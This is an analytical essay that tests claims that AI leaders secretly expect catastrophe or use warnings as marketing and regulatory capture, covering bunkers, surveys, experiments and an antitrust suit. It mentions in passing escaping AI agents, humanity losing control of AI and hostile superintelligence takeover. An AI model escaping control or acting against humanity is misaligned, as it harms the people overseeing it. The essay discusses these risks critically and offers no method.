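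A remote house with guards makes sense if the danger is a mob, and stored food would help during months of unrest. Neither would be much use if AI killed everyone. A billionaire's house in New Zealand is therefore weaker evidence that he expects extinction than that he expects unrest.

### Where the stories come from

People most often repeat a remark Altman made to The New Yorker in 2016, when he was president of Y Combinator, which invests in start-ups, and OpenAI was less than a year old. SFist (2016) quoted the passage, in which Altman described how the world might end. He began with a lethal synthetic virus, because a Dutch laboratory had made bird flu far more contagious. He said the other popular scenarios were an attack by AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources. He said he tried not to think about it too much, but he had guns, gold, antibiotics, batteries, water, Israeli gas masks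 and a large piece of land at Big Sur, California. His backup plan for a pandemic was to fly to New Zealand with the investor Peter Thiel, who had a house there.

Altman said this on the record to a reporter, so the original is about as close to its source as such evidence gets. His remark began with a virus, but later retellings made it mainly about AI. Fortune (2023) merged two of his scenarios into one, in which AI uprisings drive nations to fight over resources. The full headline of The Deep Dive's *An Old Profile Reveals Sam Altman Has Guns and IDF Gas Masks* gave a possible AI takeover as the reason he had them. Harrison Dupré quoted the 2016 remark but described the stockpile as a provision for "AI-inflicted armageddon". In November 2026, ten years after the remark, RBC's *Spiegel рассказал, как «князья ИИ» готовятся к концу света* (2026), a Russian summary of a Der Spiegel article,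 used the present tense to describe Altman stocking up on weapons, gold and medicine.

Karen Hao's 2025 book about OpenAI, *Empire of AI*, describes a meeting in the summer of 2023 between Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and a group of new researchers. Sutskever began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", and a researcher interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," he replied, adding that going in would be optional. In the passage that Slashdot reproduced, Hao attributes the exchange to a researcher who was in the room. Most readers learned of it from news stories about a magazine excerpt of the book, which relied on a witness's memory of a meeting two years earlier.

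That is still decent evidence. Hao interviewed dozens of current and former employees, and NDTV noted that Sutskever raised the subject on other occasions, so the story is less likely to rest on a single misheard joke. Sutskever did not respond to a request for comment from Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*. But Hao reported an intention, and the new researcher's confusion suggests that it was not widely known inside the company. The BBC's *Tech billionaires seem to be doom prepping. Should we all be worried?* adds that nobody knows whom Sutskever meant by "we".

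Sutskever also gave a reason for the bunker, which many retellings omit. He thought governments everywhere would want such a powerful technology, and that the scientists who had built it would need protection. On this account, he feared that people would fight over an AI that worked. NDTV presented the bunker as protection from an end-of-the-world "rapture", but that word came from another researcher, who was telling Hao what Sutskever and some others believed AGI would bring about.

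Mark Zuckerberg's shelter is the best documented. Smith (2024) recounted a December 2023 Wired report that the head of Meta was building a 1,400-acre compound on the Hawaiian island of Kauai, with an underground space of more than 5,000 square feet. The plans gave the space its own energy and food supplies, an escape hatch and what looked like a blast-resistant door. Almost everyone on the site had signed a nondisclosure agreement. When Bloomberg asked whether this was a doomsday bunker, Zuckerberg answered, "No, I think that's just like a little shelter," and compared it to a basement.

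Zuckerberg reportedly began work on the ranch as early as 2014, eight years before ChatGPT appeared, which makes AI a less likely explanation. An article in The Conversation argued that billionaires like him who buy up remote land want medieval-style fiefdoms, though they may look like preppers.

Thiel and the rich men who once consulted the writer Douglas Rushkoff provide little evidence about AI companies. Thiel had a New Zealand passport by 2017 and planned a bunker-like lodge in a remote part of the country, but it was never built. He co-founded the data company Palantir and does not run an AI lab. In *Step this way and escape the apocalypse*, Rushkoff describes being hired to speak about the future of technology and finding that his audience was five very rich men from technology investing and hedge funds. They wanted to know whether New Zealand or Alaska would suffer less from climate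 change, whether global warming was a greater threat than biological warfare, and how long they should plan to survive without help. Rushkoff's account is first-hand, but he doesn't name the men or identify any of them as an AI executive.

### What executives are said to say in private

Other evidence comes from people who know AI executives, or know people who do. Steven Bartlett, host of the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, interviewed Tristan Harris in November 2025, and both men said that the private conversation about AI differs from the public one (transcript in The Singju Post, 2025).

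Bartlett acknowledged that his sources were "usually one step removed". Someone he had known for years would describe hearing a terrifying account of the future from the head of one of the biggest AI companies. Bartlett would then watch the same executive talk online, mostly about abundance and a cure for cancer. Another friend, a billionaire, told him that some people running these companies put the chance of disaster well above 5 percent but felt caught in a race.

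Harris quoted a friend who had interviewed many people at the top of the industry. The friend said that when he pressed them on why they were building AI, they fell back on claiming that it was inevitable, that digital life would replace biological life, and that this would be a good thing anyway. He said they thought they would die either way, and compared them to people starting an exciting fire: "they prefer to light it and see what happens". Bartlett called this the perfect description of the private conversations.

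Harris also said that a co-founder of one of the most powerful AI companies, when asked to imagine a 20 percent chance that everyone dies and an 80 percent chance of utopia, said he would clearly accelerate. Harris's wording leaves it unclear whether he heard this from the co-founder himself. Bartlett replied that a successful friend had told him almost exactly the same thing about a conversation with the founder of "maybe the biggest AI company in the world".

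The two men's stories may count as only one piece of evidence, because neither man named the speaker and, since they have acquaintances in common, they may have heard about the same conversation. The line about the fire is even weaker evidence of what any executive thinks, because it is a friend's summary of many interviews, and perhaps nobody he interviewed said it. Other people who interview AI developers describe a more mixed picture. The journalist Jasmine Sun, whom Qureshi (2026) interviewed that June, found a fractured industry with many motives, including sincere optimism about what AI will do for humanity.

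Harris weakened the idea that the 80/20 gamble was a secret by saying that Elon Musk had given the same number on Joe Rogan's podcast. According to Harris, Musk also said that if the worst happened, he would prefer to be there to see it. Harris added that the executives "on some level all care about humanity". The introduction to the transcript is less careful than either speaker and describes the chief executives as "publicly selling only abundance and hype". In April 2026, the editor's note to another Harris interview in The Singju Post (2026) described AI chief executives, in the plural, as "reportedly building bunkers".

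The stories may still be true. Harris says half the people at the labs are his friends, and he and Bartlett are better placed than most to hear what executives say off the record. But if the stories are accurate, much of what they describe is resignation among executives who think AI is coming whatever they do and would rather control it than leave it to someone worse. Competitive pressure could make a leader feel that way without any secret plan.

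### Preparing for what one does not expect

Wealthy people in technology were preparing for disaster well before chatbots were capable enough to fear. Quartz listed several in 2017. Steve Huffman, the head of Reddit, had laser eye surgery because glasses might be hard to find if society broke down. Marvin Liao, an investor, bought weapons and took up archery. Antonio García Martínez, formerly of Facebook, put generators and thousands of rounds of ammunition on five acres of a remote island. Quartz also noted that President Kennedy had encouraged ordinary Americans to build bomb shelters during the Cold War. New Zealand's reputation as a refuge grew sharply among the rich during the Covid pandemic, but NZEdge's *Inside the Billionaire Doomsday Business Plan* quotes a luxury estate agent who said none of his clients had told him they were preparing for the end of the world.

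The bunker trade also boomed early. Rising S, an American company that builds luxury shelters, said in 2021 that customers had ordered 200 of its 232 high-end bunkers in the previous five years. The accusation is old as well. In February 2017 The Hedgehog Review wrote that Silicon Valley's survivalists were preparing for a collapse "they otherwise celebrate as disruption and innovation", which is close to what critics now say about AI leaders.

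Some billionaires may now be building shelters because of AI, but this history shows that a shelter is weak evidence of what its owner expects from AI. Hoffman guessed in 2017 that more than half of Silicon Valley's billionaires had some "apocalypse insurance", a phrase he used loosely enough to include a house in New Zealand. If half of the billionaires who expect no collapse own a refuge, those who do expect a collapse can be at most twice as likely to own a refuge. Learning that a billionaire owns a refuge would therefore at most double the odds that he expects a collapse.

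Hoffman's word "insurance" also points to what is wrong with the premise that people prepare for what they expect. Yishan Wong, a former chief executive of Reddit, said of technology's preppers that they "do not necessarily think a collapse is likely", as The Billfold's *Prepping For The Apocalypse When You Have a Lot of Money* (2017) quoted him. For someone who reasons like an insurer, a shelter is worth building when

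chance of disaster × how much the shelter improves the chance of surviving it × value of survival to the owner > cost of the shelter

Suppose a man with $100 billion, which is less than Zuckerberg has, would give all of it to stay alive. Zuckerberg's Hawaiian compound, mansions included, will cost about $270 million. If it raised the man's chance of surviving a disaster by 50 percentage points, it would be worth building as long as he put the chance of disaster above 0.54 percent. He could be 99 percent sure that nothing would happen and still have reason to build it. The same spending would be much stronger evidence that someone expected disaster if he had to sell his house to pay for it.

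Altman gave much the same explanation of his own stockpile. In a 2016 email to Business Insider, he wrote that most of his friends did not think the world was going to end, only that there was "some tiny amount of tail risk worth planning for". He said that Big Sur was his favorite place anyway and that the supplies appealed to "little boy survival fantasies", and added, "I don't expect to ever use it." He may have been playing down a remark that had embarrassed him. But he is also the only source for the stockpile, so a critic who believes he has gas masks but doubts his explanation for buying them needs a reason to trust one claim and not the other.

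Some people in AI who prepare for disaster do expect one. Huxiu's *他们不交社保了，还准备把储蓄都花光* (2026), a Chinese reprint of an older Business Insider story by Rob Price, describes a researcher at a small AI safety lab whom Price calls Henry. Henry thinks there is roughly a 50 percent chance that AI will threaten everyone's survival within a few years. He first planned a shelter against engineered diseases, made from a pressurized grow tent with stacked air filters and three years of food, for under $10,000. He later decided to buy land in California and build something more permanent. A company called Fonix sells a ready-made shelter for $39,000 and has taken advance orders. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Price that he has less money each year because he sees little point in saving for retirement.

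Henry's shelter is only a small part of what makes his belief convincing. He has also sworn off dating to work on preventing the disaster, and he gives a third of his income to AI safety charities. The evidence about Altman and Zuckerberg is a few possessions that men of their wealth might own almost whatever they expected. Henry is also a poor example of someone who hides what he expects and races ahead, because he is trying to prevent the catastrophe and told a reporter about it.

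### What a shelter could protect against

A shelter is useful only if the disaster leaves somewhere safe to return to. An essayist who writes as A. Nobody argues that a shelter would therefore be no use against an attack by a superintelligence. The owner of a bunker can wait for the dust to settle after an asteroid strike, but a hostile AI would still be there when he came out. He would also depend on stored supplies, spare parts and hired workers, any of which the AI could cut off. The essay is far too sure of what such an AI would do, but it is right on the narrower point that no one has explained how an air filter and a steel door would protect him from an opponent that can out-plan all of humanity.

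Altman seems to agree. At a conference in October 2023, the Wall Street Journal's Joanna Stern asked him whether he was worried enough about AI to have a bunker. He said he had "structures" but not a bunker, and didn't explain what the structures were. "None of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong," he added, according to Business Insider.

Shelters could be more useful in lesser disasters. Henry's tent might protect him from a disease designed with AI's help, and a guarded compound might be useful while governments fought over the technology, which was Sutskever's worry. Remote land also offers some safety from riots, though perhaps less than its owners think. A billionaire's former bodyguard told the BBC that in a real emergency, the security team's first priority would be to get rid of the boss and take the bunker for themselves. If AI leaders are building shelters because of AI, they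 have in mind a disaster that some people survive, so the bunkers that made the extinction version popular give it almost no support.

### What is left to conceal

The two chief executives at the center of the argument have both warned of the dangers in public, so the premise that leaders tell the public something rosier than they believe fits them poorly. Amodei publicly put the chance of disaster at 10 to 25 percent. In January 2023, four months before he signed the statement on extinction, Altman said that the bad outcome was "lights-out for all of us", as Bove (2023) reported in Fortune. On 2 September 2026, the day before the release of GPT-6 Astra, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody".

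The other two versions have also been discussed publicly. Altman named "economic shocks" among his worries in 2023, and Hoffman described the fear of a backlash to a national magazine. The wealthy do keep quiet about where their refuges are and what is in them. Hoffman said that telling someone you were buying a house in New Zealand was "kind of a wink, wink". But this secrecy can have ordinary reasons. A refuge is less safe if everyone can find it, and a rich person who wanted only privacy would ask carpenters to sign the same confidentiality agreements.

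Zuckerberg fits the premise of a secret fear better, since Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement and he has mostly described the future AI will bring in glowing terms. But the reports about his Hawaii shelter don't connect it to AI. He has also given no sign of sharing the fears that Altman has stated publicly, so the argument looks strong only when someone combines Altman's fears with Zuckerberg's blast door and attributes both to "AI leaders" in general.

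A defender of the theory can reasonably reply that public warnings are vaguer and milder than private ones. The extinction statement contains no probability and no date. Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that "If this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" (Fortune, 2023), which is much milder than "lights-out". He has also predicted that AGI will pass with surprisingly little effect on society, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI scientists wanted "a doomsday bunker" before AGI surpasses human intelligence*. An executive who publicly admits to "a risk" but privately thinks disaster is more likely than not would be hiding something important, even if everything he said in public was true.

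This is the version of the theory most worth investigating, but so far the evidence for it is thin. Altman's mild and alarming statements are all public, so they show that he adjusts his tone to his audience or changes his mind, but not which tone he uses in private. The only figure in the accounts of private conversations, a 20 percent chance that everyone dies, is within the range Amodei has given publicly. The casual manner that Bartlett found so shocking would be new, but retelling distorts tone more than any other part of a conversation.

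Showing a real gap between what AI leaders say in private and in public would require a dated private statement from a named leader and a public answer to the same question from about the same time. The difference would have to be large, because nearly everyone speaks more loosely to friends than in official settings. If a chief executive wrote to his co-founder that collapse was probable by 2030, and assured Congress in the same month that it was remote, that would settle the matter for that executive. Sudden preparations by several leaders would be nearly as strong evidence, for example if they moved their families and money right after an alarming test result that their companies had not announced. Private messages that expressed no more worry than public statements would count against a gap. Bartlett's friend could do much to resolve the question by naming the chief executive and writing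 down what he said and when.

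## The view that warnings of danger are a commercial plot

People who believe in the secret bunkers think AI leaders are more frightened than they admit. People who call the warnings a commercial plot think the leaders are less frightened than they claim, or have found a profitable use for whatever fear they feel. Critics on the left made the idea popular, and the Republican politicians Ted Cruz and JD Vance have since put forward versions of it, according to Garrison Lovely (2024), in *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*

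These critics disagree about the plot's purpose. Some say the warnings advertise the product, and others say they distract from harm AI is already doing. Some think the companies want rules that shut out competitors, and others think the warnings disguise an agreement among rivals to slow down. Evidence against one of these claims is often irrelevant to the others.

### What the plot is supposed to achieve

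The advertising claim is that warnings of danger promote the product, since a machine powerful enough to end civilization would presumably also be useful to businesses. The summary at the top of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) says that stories of escaping AI agents and coming disaster "generate press and impress potential investors". Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic, opens the essay itself more mildly, asking readers to treat the industry's warnings with some caution.

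The science writer Philip Ball makes a broader complaint in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026). He argues that technology companies have cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions are beyond the rest of us, and that the supposed danger of AI is part of it. But he adds that "they now seem to believe this myth themselves", which would mean they aren't lying about the danger.

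In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* (2026), Natasha Lennard calls talk of existential risk "a highly convenient way to not address the already known harms" of AI, whatever tech executives believe. She finds the timing of the September 2026 warnings suspicious because they came as opposition to data centers was growing and schools were banning AI from classrooms. Bode blames the press instead in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026). He thinks its obsession with doomsday hides the deadlier problem that the agencies meant to protect the public no longer work.

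The claim about competitors is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's chief adviser on AI, made it in October 2025, after Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fears. Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was hurting start-ups. *Is the AI Threat a Corporate Strategy?* (Ahmadzai, 2026) makes a left-wing version of the charge, and its summary accuses corporations of "orchestrating a panic" to invite rules that protect the powerful.

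In *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (2026), the novelist and technology columnist Cory Doctorow suggests that the rival American companies would love to stop fighting one another and have protection from China, and may have found the story that makes this possible. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had actually made an agreement. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they object to rivals agreeing that progress "should be slower than competition would otherwise produce".

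Some of these claims are hard to reconcile. Companies that use warnings as a distraction want regulators to leave them alone, while companies that use them to seek regulatory capture want regulators to act. A company could want both, for example if it welcomed rules about extinction but resisted rules about data centers. But if a critic calls it capture when a company supports a law and greed when it opposes one, nothing the company does could count as evidence against the critic's theory.

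### Who else is worried

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander calls all the stories about stock prices, distraction and capture "clearly false". He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that the leaders were worried before they had companies, and that such a plot would be stupid. Alexander is not a neutral judge, because he helped Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former insiders he cites, write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI may wipe out humanity.

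His main evidence about outside experts is a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Most were academics with no company affiliation. More than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". About 72 percent wanted the field to give safety research a higher priority.

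People chose whether to answer, and worried researchers may have been more likely to do so. When Grace's group ran the survey in 2023, about 15 percent of the researchers it invited took part. If worried researchers were twice as likely as others to respond in 2024, a share of one half among respondents would mean one third of the whole field. That would still be a lot of people, most of whom have no AI model to sell.

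Answers also vary with the wording of the question. When the group asked about extinction in three slightly different ways in 2023, the share of respondents who gave it at least a 10 percent chance ranged from 38 to 51 percent. Forecasts in that survey were also unstable. In aggregate, the researchers surveyed gave machines an even chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but an even chance of being able to take over every occupation only by 2116. People who can build AI systems can't necessarily predict how AI will affect the world.

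The survey is poor evidence of how large the danger is, but it does show that fear of AI is common among people with no stake in the companies, which is all Alexander needs it for. It doesn't support his stronger claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gives no comparable figures for company staff.

He also names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who have both warned of catastrophe, and Yann LeCun, who says he isn't worried. The three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honor. LeCun runs an AI company worth $3 billion, so if a financial stake discredits a speaker, it discredits his reassurance as much as Sam Altman's warnings. Lovely describes LeCun as one of the loudest promoters of the idea that the industry spreads fear to capture its regulators.

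Hinton is a less independent witness than Alexander suggests, since he worked at Google for a decade before he resigned. Kokotajlo, Jacob Coxon and Paul Christiano, whom Alexander also cites, all used to work at AI labs. Dave Karpf raises a related doubt in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in* (2026). He writes that practically the whole AI safety community also belongs to the Rationalists, a movement that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing on how to think clearly. Agreement among people who learned an argument from the same essays is weaker evidence than agreement among people who reached it independently.

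People who share friends and reading lists often come to share fears, so their warnings are not fully independent evidence of danger. These shared influences also offer an explanation of the warnings that doesn't require a corporate plot.

### Worry before there was anything to sell

Many people worried about the danger before the companies existed, which suggests that the companies didn't invent it. Alan Turing told an audience in 1951 that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Ball says the industry itself imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, but his own article mentions Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and Stephen Hawking's regular prophecies, and neither man ran an AI company.

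The leaders now under suspicion were also talking about the danger before they led AI companies. Alexander points out that Dario Amodei, who then had no job in technology, was discussing the risk with Yudkowsky in 2013. Altman made his remark about the greatest threat to humanity in 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI.

Early statements are good evidence that the belief in danger came before the business. They are weaker evidence about motives today, since a person can start out frightened and later discover that fear is useful. Altman spoke of the danger and the business together very early on. Lovely quotes him saying in June 2015 that AI would probably destroy the world, but that people would build "great companies" first. He was probably joking, but the remark suggests that he could both believe in the danger and want to profit from the technology.

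### Whether fear is good for business

Alexander also argues that the plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". Events in September 2026 partly support him. AI stocks fell during the wave of warnings, as even Lennard concedes. President Trump attacked the warnings as a hoax, and the companies' customers sued them. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so deliberately frightening investors would have been an odd choice.

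The warnings could still have been planned as marketing even though they went badly, since companies often run foolish campaigns. Talk of danger has also sometimes brought the labs useful attention. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a text generator called GPT-2 and withheld the full version for fear of misuse. Newspapers around the world ran stories about an AI too dangerous to release, and OpenAI released the full version that November.

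The content of the warnings is harder to explain as advertising. A company that wants to seem powerful can say its model will transform medicine or do the work of a thousand programmers. It gains nothing by adding that it can't control the model. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic admitted, alongside his warning, that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence. That admission is unlikely to reassure a business choosing a supplier. Investors might be less put off, because they are buying a stake in what the company could become and can tell themselves that someone will solve the problem.

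Lovely argued that if talk of extinction serves the interests of big technology companies, their chief executives should be among those who talk about it most. In December 2024, when nine of the world's ten most valuable companies were technology firms, he reviewed their leaders' statements. He found that Musk was the only current head of such a firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk.

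The others mostly played the risk down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea of an AI overlord overhyped. When an interviewer asked Mark Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, told The New Yorker that AI was "no different than how microwaves work". Tim Cook of Apple called for regulation but did not answer the question about extinction.

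Sundar Pichai of Google was a partial exception. He told CBS in 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it, though the correspondent, in a voice-over, took him to mean disinformation and fake images.

Lovely's article retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about an executive who thought such warnings would hurt his business. In 2014, Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting, hoping to get him to tone down his warnings. According to Metz, Zuckerberg worried that lawmakers would get the impression that companies like Facebook might harm the world. He expected this fear to lead to regulation, which he did not want.

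Lovely's evidence is strong against a plot by "Big Tech" as a whole but weaker against a plot by a few labs, because companies in different positions gain from different messages. Nvidia sells chips to everyone and would lose from any slowdown, whereas a leading lab might gain from rules that its followers can't afford. A reader of Lovely's article made a similar point by quoting *Open (For Business)*, a paper on the politics of open-source AI by David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah West. Microsoft stood to benefit from either of two opposing positions described in the paper. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, argued for leaving open-source AI unregulated, while OpenAI, which Microsoft funds, argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open at all.

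Altman's record is hard for either side to explain. Lovely found that he had softened his tone as OpenAI approached profitability. In November 2023 Altman said he didn't think we were all going to go extinct, and in a September 2024 blog post he named no danger more specific than disruption to jobs. Lovely attributes the change to investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation, which push executives toward reassurance. But in September 2026, with a share sale in preparation, Altman endorsed a slowdown, which commercial pressure toward reassurance does not explain. A cynic could explain this pattern or its opposite equally easily, for example by saying that Altman needed fear to recruit scientists in 2015, calm to win customers in 2024 and fear again to shape the law in 2026.

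### Testing the distraction claim

The claim that warnings of existential risk distract from AI's immediate harms is the one claim about a plot that researchers have tested by experiment. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. They registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards. They published the results in the journal PNAS in 2025 as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

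Hoes and Gilardi had some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read about its immediate effects on society, such as bias, or about its benefits. The researchers then measured how concerned participants were about catastrophic and immediate harms. If worry about extinction crowds out worry about present harms, people who had read the catastrophic headlines should have been less concerned about the immediate ones.

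The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe, while their concern about immediate harms stayed as high as before. In every group, people worried much more about immediate harms than about extinction. The Quinnipiac poll of September 2026 fits this pattern, since most of its respondents feared for human survival but worried more about people using AI to hurt others.

This is good evidence against the idea that ordinary readers have a fixed amount of worry, which warnings of doomsday use up. It doesn't rule out other kinds of distraction. Participants read a few headlines and answered questions soon afterwards, which is very different from following months of coverage. More importantly, institutions have limited time and staff, even if people can worry about several things at once. A legislative committee that can hold ten hearings a year and devotes four of them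 to superintelligence has six left for everything else, however worried its members are about data centers. A newspaper has a similar limit because it has only so many reporters. To test for that kind of distraction, someone would have to count hearings, bills and articles before and after a wave of warnings, and compare them with what would probably have happened otherwise.

Even there, alarm about extinction may not displace other concerns. It might get a committee interested in AI, and the members might then also ask about wastewater from data centers. Lennard's own examples suggest this, because opposition to data centers and classroom AI grew while industry leaders were talking about doom.

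She also says the talk is a convenient way for executives to avoid addressing known harms, an effect the experiments did not measure. An executive who spends an interview on the fate of humanity gets fewer questions about his company's water use, whether or not the audience is fooled. Reporters could fix this by asking about those harms.

### Sincere people and profitable rules

Alexander's arguments are mostly about whether the warnings are sincere. A charge of regulatory capture could be true even if they are, because a company can believe its own warning and still ask for the version of a law that suits it.

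In a 1983 article called "Bootleggers and Baptists", the economist Bruce Yandle described how people with moral motives and people with financial ones can support the same law. Baptists in the American South campaigned to close liquor stores on Sundays because they thought drinking was sinful. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they removed the legal competition one day a week. The two groups didn't have to meet for the Baptists' moral argument to help the bootleggers make money. Even if legislators knew that the Baptists were sincere, they would still have had to find out separately who profited.

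Anthropic's critics suspect it of being both sincere and self-interested. A company that sincerely fears the dangers of AI and has billions of dollars at stake can make self-serving proposals without lying. It only has to be a little quicker to see the merits of safety measures it can easily afford. Motivated reasoning of this sort would leave no incriminating memo, and Amodei's conversations in 2013 do not rule it out.

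One can therefore look for regulatory capture by asking whom the proposed rules would burden. Suppose a law requires safety testing that costs $5 million a year. That is 0.01% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. A law that exempts small companies puts the burden on large ones instead. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Anthropic endorsed shortly before Sacks accused it, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. That is hard to reconcile with a strategy of driving out start-ups, though the law could still help the biggest labs compete against a large rival that currently does less safety work.

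Sacks makes two accusations in one sentence, and they need different evidence. "Fear-mongering" implies that Anthropic exaggerates the danger, and its founders' long history of worrying about it counts against that. He could still be right about "regulatory capture", which concerns the rules, even if Anthropic isn't exaggerating.

The labs' opposition to binding law also makes regulatory capture harder to believe. Lovely notes that Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought Senate Bill 1047, California's first attempt to impose binding safety requirements on the most advanced models, and that the governor vetoed it in 2024. Someone who believes in capture could fairly answer that incumbents only want rules that favor them, but would then have to explain which rules those are and how they would keep competitors out.

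Reason, a magazine suspicious of regulation in general, offers a version of this view that involves no plot. *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) blames fear of superintelligence for decisions that make AI less transparent and concentrate it in fewer companies. Because this claim is about consequences, an economist could check it by counting the companies able to train advanced models before and after a rule takes effect, without knowing what Amodei or Altman believes.

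### The subscribers' lawsuit

The four subscribers make the most specific accusation. They filed *Buist v. Anthropic* in federal court in northern California on behalf of everyone in the country who pays for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini. They say the companies agreed to slow down, mostly on 12 September 2026. That day Amodei published his essay calling for industry-wide cooperation on pacing, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each replied in public that they agreed.

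*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the subscribers also point to a July 2026 statement by employees of several labs. The signers asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development, and described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". This is weak evidence of a pact, because the signers were employees rather than the companies themselves, and they were complaining that nobody felt able to slow down.

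The September endorsements are better evidence. In Twombly the Supreme Court required facts that suggest an actual agreement, and chief executives who publicly endorse a rival's proposal on the day it appears have done more than behave alike. Interstate Circuit v. United States (1939) also helps the subscribers, because it concerned an invitation to competitors, and Amodei's essay was a public invitation. The manager of a Texas cinema chain sent eight film distributors a letter that named all eight as recipients and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on competing theaters. They did much of what he asked. The Supreme Court held that competitors can form an illegal conspiracy by knowingly accepting an invitation to a common plan, even if they never discuss it with each other.

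But the distributors actually changed their terms. To win, the subscribers will have to show that the four companies made a commitment and that it harmed customers. Saying that the industry should slow down does not commit a company to delaying a particular model. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests he thinks the real negotiations have yet to begin. Altman's reply helps the subscribers more. He wrote that "we do not believe we need to wait for an anti-trust exemption" to start work on giving the public confidence in AI safety, but he could have meant work that OpenAI would do alone.

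The companies' sincerity would be a weak defense in court. In 1978 a national society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding before the Supreme Court, arguing that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court refused to accept that competition itself was too dangerous to allow. Companies have wide protection when they ask the government for rules, even rules that would hurt their rivals. The subscribers say they don't object to that, or to each company deciding by itself to slow down.

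The lawsuit is unusual as a theory about hidden motives because the alleged agreement is public. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* describes users accusing the companies of "publicly agreeing" to slow down. Antitrust law forbids some agreements whether or not they are secret, but a conspiracy in the ordinary sense needs secrecy. The subscribers' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also treats the danger as real, warning that AI "could kill us all" if the companies control safety through private, self-serving deals.

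So the subscribers may have a case even though they haven't uncovered a plot. Proving that the four men coordinated secretly would require evidence of private contact before 12 September, such as messages in which they agreed on what each would say or which models they would hold back. Their same-day replies are a reason to ask about such contact, but quick replies would also be expected when the head of a major lab publishes an essay that is widely read in the industry.

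The case has not got far enough to produce such documents. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) described it as still at the complaint stage in an update of 3 October 2026. No judge had certified the class, which would let the four subscribers represent all the others.

### Skepticism and "psyops"

Karpf shows that someone can reject the warnings without believing in a plot. Two days after Coxon resigned, Karpf wrote that the alarm "isn't just marketing hype" and that the people raising it believe what they say, but that their belief is no reason for anyone else to share it. He attributes their belief to the Rationalist community they belong to. Others can check this explanation by looking at who the signers and resigners are, where they met and what they read. He would have to abandon it if most of the worried researchers turned out to have no connection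 to the Rationalists.

In *AI could kill all humans!*, written about the same events on the same day, Jim Stewartson (2026), who once ran an AI games studio, attributes them to "the Unrelenting Psyops of the Chatbot Industrial Complex". A psyop, or psychological operation, is a military term for a planned effort to manipulate what an audience thinks and feels. Stewartson notes that Hubinger backed Coxon within minutes, that Coxon gave many television interviews within a day and that his post had 158 million views. He also traces money from Silicon Valley billionaires to organizations that warn about AI.

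Each of these facts is about as likely without a psyop as with one. Hubinger probably replied quickly because he had been Coxon's colleague and agreed with him. Television producers call people whose posts go viral. Rich men did pay for organizations that worry about AI, but some of them may have been worried themselves. Stewartson also suggests that the industry resembles a cult more than a business. That may be unfair, but it doesn't fit well with a psyop, whose organizers wouldn't need to believe their own warnings as cult members would.

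The word "psyop" has become popular with people who have very different politics. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) describes accounts on X that dismiss concern about AI safety as a psyop, perhaps on behalf of the big technology companies, and accuse the people who voice it of pushing left-wing or globalist agendas. Johnston suspects that people in the industry are promoting the accusation.

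Calling every warning a psyop implicates too many people. A believer has to see participants or dupes in the hundreds of academics in Grace's survey, in Hinton, who left Google, and in Coxon, who quit and denied that his post was a marketing stunt. Keeley worried about distrust spreading in this way. Other accusations were more specific. Sacks accused one named company of seeking particular rules, and the subscribers named four companies and a date in court.

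## The view that leaders believe the warnings and race under competitive pressure

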